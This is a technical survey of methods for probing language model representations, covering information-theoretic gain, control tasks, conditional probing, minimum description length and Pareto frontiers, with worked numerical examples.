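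"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" concludes that part-of-speech labelling is not a very informative probing task, because most words are hardly ambiguous. The counts support this for languages such as Finnish, where knowing the word leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech. The individual information gains are less reliable, because they are reported without error bars and the Marathi figure for part of speech is based on 412 test tokens.

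### Giving the probe both vectors

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out a mismatch between how the gain is defined and how it is estimated. The gain is a conditional quantity that measures what R adds when c(R) is already known, but the probe on R never receives c(R). It has to extract everything from the contextual vector, including the information that the control probe receives directly as input.

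This doesn't affect a perfect probe, which can recover the word from the contextual vector, but it can greatly affect a real one. They imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Ambiguous words are rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one on static word vectors. The estimated gain would then be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the contextual information that the gain is supposed to measure.

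Their remedy is to train one probe on the control vector and the representation together, and another on the control vector with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in performance between the two probes measures what the representation adds. They tried this on ELMo with linear probes and 17 part-of-speech tags, using ELMo's own context-free word vectors as the control. With the usual subtraction, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When both probes had the control vector, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from information about the word itself becoming harder to read, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected in 2019.

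Multilingual BERT's negative gains may have a similar cause. A Turkish word's usual tag could be harder to predict from its BERT vector than from its fastText vector, even if the BERT vector adds information about the context. Subtracting two separate losses can't show whether this is the case.

### What a perfect probe would measure

Better probes would shrink both KL terms. Pimentel and colleagues also considered what the gain would measure if both terms were zero, and their answer led them to doubt probing as a whole.

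Their argument assumes that every contextual vector is unique: if two tokens come from different sentences, or from different positions in one sentence, their vectors differ. BERT then maps each sentence S to its own sequence of vectors, and some inverse function, however complicated, maps the vectors back to the sentence. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions gives

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

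The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all of its terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The same is true of a single token's vector, because under the assumption that vector identifies both the sentence and the token's position in it.

The proof uses nothing about BERT except that its vectors are unique. It would work equally well for any other encoder with this property, whatever its training. With perfect probes, the gain over a type-level control becomes

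I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W).

The representation R no longer appears. The remaining quantity is how much the rest of the sentence adds to what the word itself reveals about its label, which is a property of the language, such as Turkish or English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insights about language but none about the representation. They therefore call looking for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

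### How safe is the assumption of unique vectors?

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points in the vector space, so different inputs are vanishingly unlikely to get exactly the same vector. They leave aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The argument is plausible but is not a proof, because a network doesn't place its vectors at random, and some of its operations can map different inputs to the same output.

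Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models. For any two different texts, the distance between their last-token vectors is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, where random initial weights land with probability zero. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two texts different vectors. They also show that gradient descent does not move the weights into this measure-zero set in any finite number of steps.

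They then looked for collisions in practice and found no two identical vectors among 100,000 texts, after about five billion comparisons per model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports the same for LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its vectors. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's vectors without error.

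The proof doesn't cover BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions. It covers decoder-only models, which compute each vector from the words so far, so "love" has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and "love them or leave them". The 2020 assumption needs a correction for these models, because vectors in the middle of a sentence are not unique to that sentence. A perfect probe on such a vector would measure how much the word and everything before it reveal about the label, which is still a fact about the language.

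The proof also applies to untrained networks with random initial weights. A perfect probe would find as much information about parts of speech in an untrained decoder as in a trained one, so the comparison between the two that Zhang and Bowman relied on would show no difference.

### Ease of extraction

Few researchers disputed the theorem's mathematics, but they responded to it in different ways. Hewitt and colleagues compare a document with its encrypted version. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but extracting that information from the encrypted version without the key would take an enormous amount of work. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. *Before the Choice* (2026) takes a similar position on current language models. It argues that the input already determines the hidden states, so the question is how a model organises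 existing information and whether it uses it.

Pimentel and colleagues had drawn much the same lesson. If I(T;R) is the same for every encoder with unique vectors, then any difference in loss between two such encoders comes from the KL term. That term depends on how hard it is for a probe to learn the true distribution from the vectors and labels it gets. BERT differs from the plain sentence in making the syntax easier to extract, and their negative gains showed that this mattered in practice. They therefore urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt it themselves. They argued that counting a probe's layers would not be adequate, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units.

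*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a recent reanalysis, places probe scores between a floor, which is what a restricted part of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The floor serves as a control function, and the ceiling comes from the data-processing inequality. One of the models is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. A floor based on who placed each disc, but not on which discs were later flipped, reaches 80 per cent. A linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty reaches only 74 per cent, so its gain is negative. But when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reaches 99 per cent, against a floor of 81. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels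 into the other, so the information is practically the same in both cases, but a linear probe can easily extract only one version.

Several researchers from the 2020 paper went on to look for a definition. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed that probing makes no sense if only accuracy matters, but found that simplicity alone is no better a guide. With the simplest probes, one-hot vectors beat BERT on part of speech, because the word's identity is the best single clue and one-hot vectors encode it directly. Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. They also recommended full dependency parsing as a harder task, on which contextual vectors did far better than static ones.

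Pimentel and Cotterell traced the problem to the 2020 analysis's assumption of unlimited training examples. They instead measured how much information a probe can extract after a given number of examples. By this measure, processing a sentence can add information, and a negative value is no longer an error but means that a learner with so few examples would do better to ignore the vectors. Values were negative for BERT and similar models on dependency labels when labelled data were very scarce. On English parts of speech, probes on random vectors started far behind those on fastText and slowly approached them as the data grew, as one would expect if both contain the same information.

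Restricting the probe also restores the difference between trained and untrained networks. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) gave their probe the same form as one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Relying on the theorem, they used a single estimate of the mutual information for all the models, 31.2 bits about the dependency tree per English sentence. The restricted probe extracted up to 28.0 of these bits from BERT but could not extract most of them from an untrained network with the same architecture.

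## The argument that the two controls are equivalent

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a difference between two accuracies, in percentage points, and Pimentel and colleagues define gain as a difference between two losses, in bits. Zhu and Rudzicz put both on the same scale and asked how far each is from I(T;R), the mutual information between the label and the representation. They conclude in the abstract of the published paper that these errors are "identical (modulo irrelevant terms)".

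The mathematics requires only the identity cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL and subtraction. It is harder to decide which assumptions about the controls are justified and which of the leftover terms are irrelevant.

### Selectivity in bits

Zhu and Rudzicz replace the accuracies in selectivity with cross-entropy losses, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this departs from the original. They do it so that they can compare the error with that of the control function. A good probe has high accuracy but low loss, so the order of subtraction has to be reversed:

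selectivity in bits = loss on the control task − loss on the real task.

This can change how probes compare, as well as the units. In the earlier example of "love", the probes that gave the likelier label a probability of 75 and 85 per cent had losses of 0.574 and 0.485 bits. Both always choose that label, so both have an accuracy of 90 per cent and, with a control accuracy of 50 per cent, a selectivity of 40 points. With a control loss of 1 bit, however, their selectivities are 0.426 and 0.515 bits.

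The derivation applies only to selectivity in bits, because it splits cross-entropy into entropies and a KL term. Accuracy can't be split this way, and it doesn't depend on how confident a probe is as long as the probe's first choice stays the same. It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether the original selectivity, which is based on accuracy, behaves similarly.

### Three probes and their losses

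The identity for cross-entropy holds for any label, any input and any probe, so it applies to the controls as well. Let C be the control label, and let c(R) be the altered vector that a control function produces. (Zhu and Rudzicz write c(T) for the control label. This could suggest that it is computed from the real label, but "cat" and "dog" are both nouns and get different control labels.) The argument compares three probes:

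| Probe | Predicts | From | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | T | R | H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(real) |
| Random labels | C | R | H(C) − I(C;R) + KL(labels) |
| Random inputs | T | c(R) | H(T) − I(T;c(R)) + KL(inputs) |

H(T) and H(C) are the entropies of the real and control labels. I(C;R) is the information the representation contains about the control label, and I(T;c(R)) is the information the altered vector contains about the real label. Each KL term measures how far a probe's probabilities are from the true ones for its task. For example, KL(labels) compares the probe's q(C|R) with the true p(C|R), averaged over the representations.

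### The error with random labels

Selectivity in bits is the second loss minus the first:

[H(C) − I(C;R) + KL(labels)] − [H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(real)].

Collecting terms of the same kind gives

I(T;R) − I(C;R) + [H(C) − H(T)] + [KL(labels) − KL(real)].

Now suppose that the control labels are independent of the representations. The mutual information between them is

I(C;R) = average of log₂ [p(C,R) / (p(C) p(R))].

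Independence means that p(C,R) = p(C) p(R). The ratio is then always 1, its logarithm is 0, and I(C;R) disappears. What remains is the quantity of interest minus an error:

selectivity in bits = I(T;R) − Δₕ,

where Δₕ = KL(real) − KL(labels) + [H(T) − H(C)].

A positive Δₕ means the measured value is too low. If the probe fits the real task about as well as it fits the control task, the KL terms nearly cancel.

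The last bracket is a constant, because the two entropies depend only on how often each label occurs. Hewitt and Liang drew their control labels with the same frequencies as the real tags, which keeps the constant close to zero. Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits for English with 16 tags. If the 16 control labels were equally likely, their entropy would be 4 bits and the constant would be −0.39 bits. Even with perfect probes, the measured value would then be 0.39 bits too high.

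This kind of error is the same for every probe, so it can't change which probe ranks best on a given task. It does matter to anyone who interprets the difference as an amount of information or compares tasks with different label sets.

### The error with random inputs

For the control function, Pimentel and colleagues had already derived the error. The measured gain is the third loss minus the first, which equals G − Δₚ, where G is the true gain, I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)), and

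Δₚ = KL(real) − KL(inputs).

H(T) cancels this time because both probes predict the real labels, so no constant remains. The formula doesn't require the inputs to be random. But Δₚ is an error relative to G and Δₕ is an error relative to I(T;R), so comparing them makes sense only if G and I(T;R) are the same quantity.

They are the same if the altered vector is independent of the real label. In that case I(T;c(R)) is zero and G = I(T;R).

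### Subtracting one error from the other

The two methods could use different probes for the real task, so Zhu and Rudzicz give them separate parameters, θ for the control task and φ for the control function. With these labels, the difference between the errors is

Δₕ − Δₚ = [KL(real, θ) − KL(real, φ)] + [KL(inputs) − KL(labels)] + [H(T) − H(C)].

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that two probes with the same hyperparameters should approximate p(T|R) equally well. The first bracket is then zero:

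Δₕ − Δₚ = KL(inputs) − KL(labels) + H(T) − H(C).

I(T;R) and the KL term of the real-task probe cancel. The two criteria are therefore equivalent up to terms that depend on the control probes and the label frequencies, which Zhu and Rudzicz call irrelevant.

There is a shorter way to check the result. If both methods use the same real-task probe, its loss appears in both differences and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

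selectivity in bits − measured gain = loss with random labels − loss with random inputs.

The two measurements can differ only by as much as the control losses do. This is true of any pair of controls, random or not. Independence simplifies the control losses to H(C) + KL(labels) and H(T) + KL(inputs), neither of which includes a term for the information R has about a label.

### The four assumptions

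The derivation depends on four assumptions, and a pair of controls can satisfy some of them without the others.

1. The control labels are independent of the representations, so I(C;R) = 0. Zhu and Rudzicz treat this as part of the definition of a control task, though it is not obvious for labels that all tokens of a word type share.
2. The control inputs are independent of the real labels, so I(T;c(R)) = 0. Without this, the measured gain estimates something smaller than I(T;R).
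3. The real-task probes fit equally well in both set-ups. A researcher can guarantee this by training one real-task probe and using it for both comparisons. It is less likely to hold if each side follows its own advice, with Hewitt and Liang choosing a probe with ten hidden units and Pimentel and colleagues the best of 50.
4. The leftover KL terms of the control probes can be ignored. In the appendix, Zhu and Rudzicz also assume that these probes learn to disregard their input, so that their predictions depend only on label frequencies. A probe trained on a finite sample may pick up accidental patterns instead.

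The same researchers return to the fourth assumption in *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), where they write that both formulations involve "some intractable terms that have to be empirically ignored". This description is more modest than "irrelevant", because a term that is hard to compute may still be large, or differ between two probes. KL terms are intractable in general, although for a completely random control the true distribution is just the label frequencies.

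Zhu and colleagues also show that subtracting a control weakens the statistical guarantee on a probing result. In learning theory, one can prove that, with high probability, a trained probe's loss lies within some margin of the best loss possible for that kind of probe. They prove that this margin doubles for a control task, where the result is a difference between two trained probes. In the bound they use, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so a researcher would need four times as many examples to restore the original margin.

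This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual errors may be much smaller. The same reasoning applies to a control function, since the gain is also a difference between two trained probes. It therefore favors neither control.

### A two-label example

In the earlier "love" example, H(T) = 1 bit, H(T|R) = 0.469 bits and the true I(T;R) is 0.531 bits. If the real-task probe gives the more likely label a probability of a little over 80 per cent when the true probability is 90 per cent, its KL term is 0.05 bits and its loss is 0.469 + 0.05 = 0.519 bits.

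A fair coin toss determines the random label of each token. (Hewitt and Liang's procedure would give all tokens of "love" the same label, which would leave nothing to predict.) H(C) is 1 bit, and no probe can have an expected loss below that. If the trained probe has learned some accidental patterns, so that for each vector it gives one label a probability of about 0.58 and the other about 0.42, its KL term is 0.02 bits and its loss is 1.02 bits.

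The random-input control keeps the real labels and replaces each vector with one chosen by a coin toss. The lowest expected loss is again 1 bit. If this probe gives the two labels probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, its KL term is 0.03 bits and its loss is 1.03 bits. All figures below are in bits.

| | Random labels | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Control loss | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Real-task loss | 0.519 | 0.519 |
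| Difference | 0.501 | 0.511 |
| True information | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Error | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Error according to the formula | 0.05 − 0.02 + 0 | 0.05 − 0.03 |

The errors differ by 0.01 bits, which is KL(inputs) − KL(labels). The constant is zero because the real labels and the control labels are both split 50/50.

Both estimates are too low here because the real-task probe fits worse than the control probes. Suppose more training reduces the real-task probe's KL term to 0.01 and its loss to 0.479. The estimates become 0.541 and 0.551, which are both too high but still 0.01 apart. Agreement between two equivalent controls is therefore not evidence that either estimate is close to the true value.

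The example also shows why the real-task probes have to fit equally well. Suppose the researcher using random inputs has a better real-task probe, with a KL term of 0.02 and a loss of 0.489, while the one using random labels keeps the original probe. The first researcher then measures 0.541 bits and the second 0.501. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.04 bits, although the representation and both controls have not changed.

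### Slips in the printed derivation

The paper's derivation contains a few slips, which appear in both the preprint and the version that Zhu and Rudzicz published at the EMNLP conference.

Zhu and Rudzicz omit logarithms in three places. Their formula for I(C;R) averages the ratio p(C,R) / (p(C) p(R)) instead of its logarithm. When C and R are independent, the ratio is 1, so the printed expression equals 1, although the mutual information is 0. The argument still works because they use only the fact that the result is constant and absorb it into the constant in Δₕ.

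The other two omissions are in the appendix, in the lines that expand the KL terms of the control probes. Without the logarithm, a perfect fit would give a divergence of 1 instead of 0. The final formula uses the unexpanded KL terms, so these two lines don't affect it.

The appendix also reverses the signs of all four KL terms when it subtracts Δₚ from Δₕ. The two error formulas in the main text give plus KL(inputs) and minus KL(labels), but the printed result has minus KL(inputs) and plus KL(labels). In the example, this would make the difference −0.01 instead of 0.01.

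The sign error doesn't change the conclusion, which concerns which terms remain and not their signs. It would matter to someone using the formula to convert one measurement into the other. Adding the correct difference to the 0.501 bits measured with random labels gives 0.511, the value measured with random inputs, while the printed formula would give 0.491.

### Usable information as the target

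The derivation assumes that a probe should estimate I(T;R). Hewitt and colleagues reject this aim and interpret baseline subtraction differently. They fix a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and define the remaining uncertainty about the label as the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach. The reduction in uncertainty is the usable information, or V-information. If a researcher measures performance in cross-entropy, subtracting a baseline estimates a difference between two amounts of usable information.

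The equivalence argument still works when the target is usable information instead of I(T;R), because only the real-task side changes. A linear probe can ignore its input and output the label frequencies, so its lowest expected loss is still H(C) on completely random labels and H(T) on completely random inputs, as it is for an unrestricted probe.

But the size and direction of the errors can change. Suppose no probe in the chosen family can do better than 0.519 bits on the real task in the example. The usable information is then 1 − 0.519 = 0.481 bits. The measured values, 0.501 with random labels and 0.511 with random inputs, are too high by 0.02 and 0.03 as estimates of the usable information. They were too low by 0.03 and 0.02 as estimates of the mutual information. Random labels therefore give the closer estimate of the usable information, while random inputs gave the closer estimate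 of the mutual information. The measured values differ by 0.01 whichever quantity is the target, so the equivalence result doesn't help a researcher choose the target.

### What Zhu and Rudzicz recommend

Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using a control to select a probe that approximates I(T;R), rather than relying only on the probe's loss on the real task. They don't prefer either control, and they consider randomising the labels equivalent to randomising the representations if the randomisation is done well.

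The derivation answers part of Pimentel and colleagues' criticism of control tasks. If the two methods have nearly the same error, a researcher can't reject random labels for being less accurate. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that a control task removes ambiguity from language and penalises memorisation. The derivation doesn't address these objections, because they concern labels that stay the same for every token of a word, while the derivation assumes labels that are independent of the representation.

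In the 2021 review of probing, Belinkov writes that Pimentel and colleagues considered control functions the better criterion, but that later work found the two criteria "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". This summary omits the condition that the randomisation be complete, without which neither I(C;R) nor I(T;c(R)) can be set to zero.

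## Measuring effort instead of subtracting a control

In the equivalence argument, a probe's KL term is an error that a good control should cancel. Several researchers think this term is the part worth measuring, because it reflects how easy the information is to extract. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which discusses Zhu and Rudzicz's decomposition, calls information content and ease of extraction "different objects".

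In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) see Zhang and Bowman's smaller training sets and Hewitt and Liang's smaller probes as indirect ways of limiting a probe's effort. They propose measuring that effort in bits.

### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose Alice and Bob both have ELMo's vectors for a corpus, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If neither knows anything about how the tags relate to the vectors, she can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits for each label from a set of K, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags. If they shared a trained probe, each label would take only −log₂ q(t|r) bits, which is the probe's loss on that label.

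But Alice trained the probe on the labels that Bob is missing, so she has to send him the probe too. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised every label would let her convey the labels without sending any bits. The minimum description length (MDL) principle therefore compares models by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data. Voita and Titov use two codes, which account for the probe in different ways.

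The variational code charges for the weights directly. Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture and on a prior α, a probability distribution over its weights. Alice then learns another distribution, β, which favours weights that predict the labels well. The codelength is

KL(β‖α) + the expected total loss on the labels, for weights drawn from β.

This KL term compares distributions over weights, whereas the earlier one compared distributions over labels. A weight adds almost nothing to the term if it can stay close to the prior, but adds many bits if it needs an exact value. Training minimises the whole sum, so extra complexity has to save more bits on the labels than it adds to the KL term. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours sparse networks, so training removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need.

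With the online code, Alice never sends the weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the random seeds and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block at −log₂ q(t|r) bits per label.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice sends another block. The blocks end at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the data and so on, up to 100.

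A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a short code. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 tokens of "love", half nouns and half verbs, and two representations that both leave a conditional entropy of 0.469 bits. One is easy to learn from and the other is hard:

| Tokens | Easy: loss per label | Easy: bits | Hard: loss per label | Hard: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 (uniform code) | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
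| Next 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 0.9 | 360 |
| Last 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Total | | 590 | | 760 |

The conditional entropy accounts for 469 bits of each total. The remaining 121 and 291 bits are the KL terms of the successive predictions, so the online code adds up, throughout training, the KL terms that the equivalence argument omits. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly describes the online code as the sum of the probe's loss along its learning curve.

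### Codelengths for real and random labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task for part-of-speech tagging. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design with low selectivity. Each cell below gives the result for the real task, then the result for the control task, with codelengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
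|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 1, the accuracies for the real tags and the random labels are less than six points apart, but the variational code for the random labels is more than five times as long. After training, the probe for the random labels was also larger, keeping 272 and 260 units in its hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a probe size that suited the real task, whereas here training determined the size.

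On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, although the random labels take a longer code. Voita and Titov comment that MDL is correct here and accuracy is not, but the accuracy result seems correct too. Layer 0 holds word vectors without context, which are enough to determine a word's random label but not the tag of an ambiguous word like "love", so accuracy should be higher on random labels. The codelength shows, in addition, that the probe needed more bits to reach that accuracy.

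Part of the difference between 85 and 470 kilobits comes from the size of the vocabulary and not from ELMo. ELMo's vectors contain no information about randomly drawn labels, so Alice has to convey a separate random label for every word type, whatever network she uses. With 40,000 word types and 4 bits per label, for example, this would take at least 160 kilobits, nearly twice the whole code for the real tags on layer 1. The comparison is still good evidence that the real tags follow a pattern that the probe can find in the vectors.

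### How stable the codelengths are

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. They conclude that MDL results are stable, so that nobody has to search for the right settings. These are the ranges for layer 1:

| | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 |
| Variational code (kilobits) | 82–85 | 468–648 |
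| Online code (kilobits) | 87–96 | 477–790 |

Codelength and accuracy are both stable across probes on the real task, but both vary a lot on the control task, where the smallest probes have the longest codes. Subtracting the real task's variational codelength from the control task's would therefore give anywhere between 385 and 566 kilobits, depending on the probe. However, the code for the random labels was longer in all ten settings and on all three layers. Accuracy was less consistent. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels in eight settings and on real labels in the other two.

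The results for different random seeds are better evidence for MDL, because they don't depend on a control. With one seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 per cent on layer 2. With another seed, it was 97.38 and 97.48 per cent, which reversed the ranking. The codelengths clearly separated the two layers for all five seeds.

### The untrained network as a baseline

A codelength of 85 kilobits doesn't show how much of the saving is due to ELMo's training. To measure this, Voita and Titov compared ELMo on seven tasks with a version that had random matrices above the word layer. In constituent labelling, the probe has to name the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase. With the online code, the labels took 1,149 kilobits from the word vectors, 1,081 from the first layer of the untrained network and 570 from the first layer of the trained one, so about 88% of the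 saving came from training. For part-of-speech tagging, the same three codelengths were 462, 294 and 192 kilobits, so the untrained network accounted for more than half of the saving. The trained network more than halved the codelength in both tasks, so without the random baseline it would not be clear that training contributed much more to one than to the other.

Voita and Titov write that codelengths are larger for the untrained network, as expected. The one exception in their results is coreference, where the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code on layer 2 took 56.8 kilobits with the trained network and 54.3 with the untrained one, while the online code took 55 and 65 respectively. The two codes usually agree, but a close comparison can depend on which one a researcher uses.

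Some researchers who have since adopted MDL still use random baselines. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to probe for features of speech sounds because ordinary probes can do well on random labels or untrained representations. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, use it to test whether a time-series model represents the frequency of a sine wave. They also run a control task with labels drawn uniformly at random, and expect a selective probe to need about as many bits for these random labels as the uniform code, or more.

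Studies also differ in how they report the result. Voita and Titov define compression as the uniform codelength divided by the measured one, so higher is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, and Pagani and colleagues subtract that inverse ratio from 1. Compression scores from different papers are therefore not comparable without checking the formula.

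### Dependence on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raised the most serious objection to MDL. The online codelength is the area under the curve of loss against number of examples, up to the size of the dataset. If the curves of two representations cross, the ranking depends on where the dataset happens to end. They measured this for part-of-speech tagging with ELMo:

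| Labelled examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

The word vectors have the shortest code in the small dataset and by far the longest in the large one. Later studies divide by the uniform codelength to compare datasets of different sizes, but this doesn't remove the effect of dataset size. On layer 1, the codelength per example fell from 2.19 to 0.11, although the task and the vectors were the same.

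Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. Their surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss above ε, until the probe reaches the target. A simpler measure, the ε sample complexity, is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the target. With ε = 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 didn't reach the target with the data available. With 461 examples, no layer reached it and the method gave only lower bounds, which are less misleading than a ranking. But researchers have to choose ε, and to attribute a result to training they would still have to measure an untrained network against the same target.

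*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* also treats effort as the number of labels. It fits a formula that depends on the number of labels D and the number of model parameters N only through D√N, so it predicts that a probe on a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to its ceiling.

The choice of code also matters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a family of models doesn't by itself determine a code. The variational code also needs a prior, and Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing* that one can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the training procedure, which affects how fast a probe learns.

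### The frontier between accuracy and complexity

*Pareto Probing* treats accuracy and complexity as separate measures instead of adding them together. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 10, 20 and 30 and accuracies of 90, 94 and 93 per cent. The third is not Pareto optimal, because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The first two form the frontier, and a researcher can compare representations by their frontiers without deciding how many points of accuracy a unit of complexity is worth.

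For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. They trained 50 probes with a limit on the rank and 50 with a penalty on the norm for every combination of language, task and representation. (For probes with hidden layers, they measured how well a probe memorises shuffled data.)

The simplest probes are more accurate with one-hot vectors than with BERT because a one-hot vector gives the word's identity directly, while BERT's vector mixes it with information about context. A simple probe on one-hot vectors can work much like a dictionary that returns a label based on the training set. In English, such a dictionary gets 86 per cent of parts of speech right. Under the nuclear norm, the simplest probes were most accurate with one-hot vectors in every language tested. In Basque, Finnish and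 Turkish, one-hot vectors did better than BERT at every level of complexity. The results from the simplest probes alone would imply that a list of words encodes more grammar than BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

The one-hot vectors probably had an advantage because they were the only representation trained along with the probe. The nuclear norm counts only the probe's weight matrix, so some of the complexity may have gone into the vectors, where the penalty doesn't apply. This might have changed the exact position of the frontier, but the argument about word identity doesn't depend on it.

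Pimentel and colleagues summarise a frontier in one number, the Pareto hypervolume, which is the area under the frontier within a fixed range of complexity. On full dependency parsing in English, this was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random vectors drawn from a normal distribution and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, however, BERT had 0.25, between random vectors at 0.24 and fastText at 0.27. The frontier still needs baselines because a hypervolume alone does not show whether a representation does better than random vectors.

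Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used such a frontier to evaluate a different kind of probe. They set some of BERT's weights to zero and looked for a remaining subnetwork that performs the task, instead of putting a network with hidden layers on top of BERT. They measured complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit the probe. Subnetworks tagged parts of speech accurately with 72 bits, while probes with a hidden layer became much less accurate when restricted to around 20,000 bits.

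Cao and colleagues also tested both probes on BERT with random weights. On dependency parsing, subnetworks scored 86.9 with the trained model, 54.3 with a random encoder on top of trained word vectors and 39.8 with everything random. A probe with one hidden layer scored 76.7, 54.1 and 42.8. The subnetwork's advantage is about ten points on the trained model and almost nothing on the random encoder, which suggests that the extra accuracy comes from what BERT has learned, something the count of bits alone couldn't have established.

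### What a representation adds to a baseline

Conditional probing, as described earlier, gives the baseline to both probes. With B for the baseline and H_V for the lowest expected loss within a family of probes, plain subtraction measures

H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|R),

while conditional probing measures

H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R).

The two differ most when B and R hold different information. For example, a small corpus might contain "sheep" as a singular or plural noun and "cut" as a present or past verb, with all four labels equally frequent. The label's entropy is then 2 bits. The baseline identifies the word, so it distinguishes nouns from verbs but nothing more. A representation could instead have lost the word and kept only the context's contribution, which is 0 for singular or present and 1 for plural or past.

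| Input to the probe | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline B | 1 bit |
| Representation R | 1 bit |
| Both | 0 bits |

Plain subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as if the representation added no information. Conditional probing gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all that context contributes. If the probe could also read the word from the representation, both formulas would give 1 bit.

In theory, the conditional value can't be the smaller of the two, because a probe that receives both vectors can ignore the baseline. But Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.17 bits with conditioning and 0.18 without it for sentiment on ELMo's first layer, so differences of a hundredth of a bit in their results are hard to interpret.

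Hewitt and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, with linear probes. From layer 4 to layer 7, the part-of-speech information measured by plain subtraction fell from 0.219 to 0.210 bits, while the conditional value stayed at 0.226. They conclude that part-of-speech information beyond what the word vectors provide remains usable much deeper in the network than researchers had thought, and that only the information already available from those vectors fades. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

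This measure doesn't count how many examples a probe needs. Hewitt and colleagues regard it as a complement to MDL and note that one could combine the two by giving the baseline to both probes and comparing codelengths. Conditioning on word vectors doesn't replace a comparison with an untrained network, because an untrained network's vectors can also add information about neighbouring words. A positive conditional value therefore shows that the network's vectors add usable information, but not that the network learned it.

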